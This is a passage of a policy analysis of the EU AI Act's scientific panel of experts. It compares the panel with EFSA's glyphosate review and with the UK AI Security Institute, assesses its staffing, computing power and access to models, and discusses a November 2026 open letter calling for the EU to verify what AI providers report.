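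Later that month, 96 scientists criticised EFSA in a letter to the Commission. They thought it had given too little weight to studies of farm workers with a type of blood cancer, and had wrongly dismissed tumours in mice by comparing the mice with animals from older experiments. They also objected that EFSA relied on company studies that other scientists could not read. Environmental groups argued more generally that manufacturers should not produce the main evidence on the safety of their own products.

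EFSA replied that it had looked at more evidence than the cancer agency because it had the unpublished studies. It had also assessed glyphosate alone, while the cancer agency had included products that mix it with other chemicals. Experts from all but one member state agreed with EFSA's conclusion. ECHA's risk committee decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

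The critics were largely right about access to the evidence. In 2019 the General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release glyphosate studies. The EU also changed the law that year. EFSA now publishes the studies in an application early in the process, and companies must notify it of the studies they commission. A panel that judges AI models on secret test results can expect the same complaint and has a weaker answer to it.

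The dispute about cancer is harder for outsiders to settle. The two agencies asked somewhat different questions and used different evidence, so their disagreement does not show that industry had captured either of them. In July 2023 EFSA found no critical area of concern that would prevent renewal, though it reported gaps in the data and a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. The final decision, after eight years of scientific advice, was still political. Member states did not reach the required majority, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years in November 2023.

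### Where the comparison fails

A medicine or pesticide is a defined product that its maker cannot sell in the EU until the authorities approve it, so the company has a strong reason to hand over its evidence. An AI company can release a model without approval. Providers must document their models, and those that follow the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a safety report by the time of release. This report is the closest equivalent to a medicines dossier, but the scientific panel has no right to see it.

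Medicines and chemicals also stay the same. Glyphosate was the same molecule in 2023 as in 2015, so each review could build on the last. But an AI company may retrain a model, change its safeguards or give it new tools within weeks, so a careful opinion can soon describe a version that nobody uses. The procedure for Hopveus took just over two years from application to refusal, and the Court's judgment came almost four years after that, by which time most frontier models would have left the market.

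Toxicologists and drug regulators also have agreed methods for many of their tests, with rules on how a laboratory must run them and keep its records. They can agree on how a mouse study should be done even when they disagree about what its results mean, as they did over glyphosate. Experts on AI models are still working out which tests measure dangerous abilities. If 60 of them had to give an opinion before every release, they would often have to either delay the model for months or approve it on weak evidence.

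This is a good reason not to copy the medicines procedure for every AI model. Requiring the panel's opinion would make more sense for the Commission's rarest and most serious decisions, such as taking a model off the market, with an exception for emergencies. The Commission would have to consider the opinion and respond to it publicly, but could still disagree.

The last difference is that the AI panel has no agency of its own. EFSA, EMA and ECHA each have several hundred staff who answer to a director and a board outside the Commission. Staff scientists can prepare a first draft and look for missing data before the committee meets. When the Commission rejects an agency's advice, it has to disagree openly with another institution, whereas the panel's disagreements with the AI Office can stay inside the Commission.

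## Whether the panel gives the EU independent technical capacity

A public body that supervises frontier AI has technical capacity if it can find out what a model can do without relying on the company that made it. To do this, it needs people who can test the most advanced models, enough of their working time, access to the models, computing power and test tools, and the freedom to reach a view and publish it. Strength in one of these rarely makes up for the lack of another. Excellent testers can say little about an unreleased model they cannot use, and an office with full access but no testers still depends on what the company's engineers choose to explain.

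"Independent" can mean independent of AI companies or independent of the Commission. If AI Office staff test a model, the EU has a judgement that does not come from the company, but nobody outside the Commission has checked it. A professor with a large grant from an AI company can contradict the Commission freely but has a reason to judge the company leniently.

### How the panel scores on each part

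| Part | What the panel has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier skills | leading researchers and several professional evaluators | strong |
| Working time | members with jobs elsewhere, unpaid for work they start themselves | weak |
| Access to models | public models; anything more comes through the Commission | weak without the Commission |
| Computing and test tools | only what members' employers lend | very weak |
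| Freedom to reach and publish a view | no instructions from anyone; opinions normally public, alerts probably not | fairly strong |

The AI Office could not have hired many of the panel's members. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates found other jobs while they waited. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which would exclude Yoshua Bengio and Adam Gleave. Both can serve on the panel without moving to Brussels or leaving their jobs.

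Working time is a much bigger problem. If each of the 60 members gave two days a month, the panel would have about 1,440 working days a year, the equivalent of six or seven full-time staff. One day a week from each member would be equivalent to 12 full-time staff. Members would also spend some of this time on reading, meetings and advice to national authorities, which would leave less for testing models.

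A few very active members could still make a large difference. Zenner credited much of the uptake of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to its vice-chairs, who brought practical expertise and "put in countless hours". The panel could work similarly if five or ten members did most of the technical work, but their employers would have to allow it.

The panel's lack of computing power affects what it can conclude from its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has warned that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

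If one attempt to break into a simulated company network costs €100 in computing and fees, giving two models 200 attempts each would cost €40,000. Panel members cannot claim back this money for projects they start themselves. A member with €4,000 could afford 20 attempts per model, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 36% chance of failing all 20.

An inexpensive test can provide good evidence of a danger if it finds one, but very little evidence of safety if it doesn't. Such tests can therefore support an alert, which requires only "reason to suspect" a risk, but they would not allow the panel to tell the Commission that a model is safe.

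On paper, the panel is reasonably independent of companies, although members who test unreleased models often need a company's permission for their work. Its independence from the Commission depends less on members' freedom of opinion than on practical arrangements, such as who selects them and who pays for their tasks.

After the November meeting, the European Commission wrote that the experts "contribute independent scientific expertise" to enforcement and that the panel would continue its work "in close cooperation" with the AI Office. The Commission's page about the Office lists the panel among the platforms through which the Office works with outside experts. This describes a panel that helps the Office do its job. That is useful, but members would have to set some of the agenda themselves to give a second opinion on the Office's decisions.

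### The AI Office's staff and critics

Most of the EU's full-time expertise on frontier models is in the AI Office. The Commission planned a staff of 140 when it set out the Office's structure in May 2024 (Eunews, 2024). After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen told him in June 2026 that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

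Later staffing figures vary. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would evaluate frontier models at 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In late September, the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

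The figures of 36 and 40 probably describe much the same team. If all 38 new people had joined it at once, it would have had nearly 80 members by September, so many of the new people either had not started or were working elsewhere in the Office. Not all new posts are for work on frontier models. The Commission wanted 53 extra staff in 2025 partly to run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision (Bertuzzi, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, 2025).

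Forty people is a small team for this work. The Office's first requests for information went to more than 30 companies, so the safety unit has little more than one person per company. The same people may have to read the replies, test models and handle any alert within two weeks. Eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) by the Czech website AI Founders. The website expects a team of the present size to enforce the rules selectively and mostly in response to complaints. If so, a good alert could be especially valuable because it would help the Office decide where to look first.

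The criticism grew in autumn 2026. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament for whom Zenner works, said the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times found that staff and money shortages had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, had already complained in the summer that the EU learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. He also called for the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

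Some of this criticism is unfair to the AI Office. It had no enforcement powers when the breach happened in July, and it sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining them. It needed better reporting, rather than more testers, to learn about a secret incident inside OpenAI. Voss has a stronger case about the months the Office took to formally question the companies about the breaches. Collecting facts about a known incident does not require a large laboratory, so staff shortages may explain only part of the delay.

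### Scientists, agencies and contractors

The Commission can also draw on the Joint Research Centre. But the centre's published studies on measuring capability, reach and training compute came from outside scientists, so the studies do not show that the centre's own staff could test a frontier model.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. This could help the EU assess cybersecurity risks, which are among the most urgent, although a company that offers access voluntarily can usually set conditions or withdraw it. ENISA's expertise also covers only some of the relevant risks, since a specialist in network security may know little about biological weapons or manipulation.

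The Commission can hire outside evaluators under contracts that pay for full-time work and computing, the two things the panel lacks most. But contractors answer the questions the Commission pays them to answer, and they may also work for AI companies. Panel members could help write the questions and check the results, as long as none of them worked for the contractor.

### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

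The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023, is an example of what a government can build when testing is the main job. According to its page for applicants, it has over 100 technical staff, its own computing resources and "priority access to top models".

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | over 140, more than 40 of them in the AI safety unit (June 2026) | over 100 technical staff (2026) |
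| Funding | €46.5 million (figure reported in 2025) | £100 million at the start; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Access to models | compulsory since August 2026 | voluntary, often before release |
| Power to fine a company | yes, through the Commission | no |

The figures are not fully comparable because the AI Office also writes guidance, promotes research and supervises some AI products, and the funding figures may cover different periods. HM Treasury did not say over how many years the institute will spend the extra £120 million announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even so, the institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the whole of the EU's safety unit. In an August job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute called itself the world's largest and best-funded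 team of its kind. Transformer reported that at least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025.

The institute also publishes results that outsiders can use. In one study, it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Science* has published the institute's large-scale experiments on how AI models persuade people. The panel, which is much younger, has not published any comparable work.

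Some of the institute's most useful work takes place before a model's release. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities through this early testing, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute's main weakness, they write, is that no law requires companies to share their models with it. A company that disliked a report could make the next test harder to arrange. The AI Office does not depend on goodwill in this way, since a provider that refuses it access risks a fine.

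The power to demand access to a model also has limits. In June 2026 the US administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated this as a further step towards normalising such cut-offs. If the US government forbade a company to give foreigners access to a model, the company might have to break either American or European law. It might also keep the model off the EU market, which would weaken the AI Office's legal claim to test it, even though criminals could still use it to attack European networks.

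The institute is not a good example of independence from government, because it is part of a ministry, which the new government decided to disband in July 2026. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. At that rate, the EU panel took one and a half generations to begin scoping its first projects.

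Being inside the government can also give experts influence. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. The EU panel can publish opinions, but it has no direct link to the Commission's president. Its special meeting with Virkkunen in October was the nearest equivalent.

### The argument that the panel supplies the capacity

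Supporters can argue that the EU now has leading experts who can warn about a model on their own initiative and have a legal route to company information. Together with the AI Office's powers, this would give Europe technical judgement that no company controls.

The first premise, that the panel has leading experts, is true. Not all 60 members are frontier AI evaluators, but a good test needs only a few people with the right skills. The other members can still be useful, for example by asking whether an experiment on English speakers is relevant to a risk in Poland.

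Members can also act on their own initiative, but this power mainly lets them raise a problem. Their best independent work will probably concern open-weight models, because a member with access to a university's computers can examine such a model without asking its developer or the Commission. If the UK institute's findings continue to hold, tests of open-weight models would show roughly what closed models could already do in cyberattacks four to seven months before. The results would come too late to prevent the first attack using a new model, but they could still help a hospital prepare for attackers who use open-weight models.

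The third premise, access to company information, is the weakest, because the legal way to get that information is through the Commission. Members therefore have the best access while working on tasks the Commission has approved, and they must keep most of what they find confidential. They can choose their own questions and discuss the answers freely when they act alone, but then they usually have only public evidence.

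Panel members can therefore make the EU much less dependent on companies. If the Commission appoints one of them to test a model, the EU no longer has to accept the provider's results. The same test is less likely to provide a check on the Commission, because the Commission chose the expert and controls the evidence.

### The argument that it does not

The panel's members work part-time, have no laboratory, rely on a secretariat inside the Commission and cannot compel a company to do anything. Some of these limits matter more than others to whether the panel gives the EU independent technical capacity.

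Part-time membership would matter less if the panel had full-time staff supporting it, as the EU's food and medicines committees do. Five or ten technical staff working only for the panel could prepare experiments between meetings and keep its test tools up to date. They would add about as much working time as all 60 members provide at two days a month, and would be available in August, when many professors are away.

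The panel's lack of a laboratory is more serious. Members can borrow computers from their universities, but a department may not want to spend its research budget on a test for the EU, and few universities have a facility secure enough for the weights of a frontier model. The panel could do without its own laboratory if the Commission gave it a computing budget and access to a secure European facility. It would need to control part of that budget, or it would again be testing only what the AI Office wanted tested.

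The secretariat cannot veto an alert, so critics may overstate its importance. A member who disagrees with the AI Office can say so in an opinion or, within the limits of confidentiality, in public, where Bengio and other well-known members can attract attention without the Commission's help.

The panel's lack of power to compel companies does not settle the question either. The UK institute has no such power, yet it has tested many models before release because companies want its help and it has staff who can provide it. The panel could also seek voluntary cooperation, but a company is unlikely to give an unreleased model to a group with no secure laboratory and no staff to run the tests.

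On balance, the critics are right that the panel cannot supply all of the EU's independent technical capacity by itself. Their argument is weaker for the EU as a whole, because the AI Office has legal powers and money that the panel lacks, while the panel has specialists whom the Office would struggle to hire. Together they could provide strong capacity if the Commission regularly used the experts for evaluations, but so far it has announced only that they contributed questions.

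### The November open letter

The non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the open letter of November 2026 to the European Council, which brings together the member states' heads of state or government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

According to Uuk, the letter's signatories argue that systemic risk changed fundamentally during 2026 because Mythos and other new models gained dangerous cyberattack capabilities. They ask the EU to fully enforce the Act and the Code of Practice, and to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including their compute use and evaluation results. They also want the EU to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI, and they argue that their plans would benefit European companies.

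Nicolas Moës, the panel's vice-chair, has led The Future Society. A provider might mention this connection if the panel later advised the Commission to take the measures demanded in the letter. However, the connection does not mean that he helped to write the letter, and wanting better verification is hardly a commercial interest.

The request for verification is the most practical part, and evaluators can check a provider's evaluation results without repeating all of its tests. Suppose a provider reports that its model completed 15% of 400 hacking tasks. Evaluators run a random sample of 100 of those tasks on the same version of the model, and it completes 31. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 23–41%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The provider may have used a smaller computing budget or given the model worse tools, and evaluators would have to examine both possibilities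 before accusing it of misreporting.

The AI Office has the legal power to obtain the tasks and the model, and a contractor could run the test. Panel members could choose the sample, decide which tools the model should have and judge the company's explanation. None of this would require a majority vote, and it would take a few specialists days rather than months. Compute claims are harder to check because rerunning the training would cost far too much, so inspectors would need data centre records and a reliable way to tell whether any were missing.

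If the same few officials chose the sample, supervised the test and advised on a fine, a provider could reasonably ask who had checked their work. The panel could provide part of that check by publishing its sampling method in advance and its conclusions afterwards. It could start on the method now, because evaluations are already among its first areas of work and it can design a sample without a laboratory or a company's permission.
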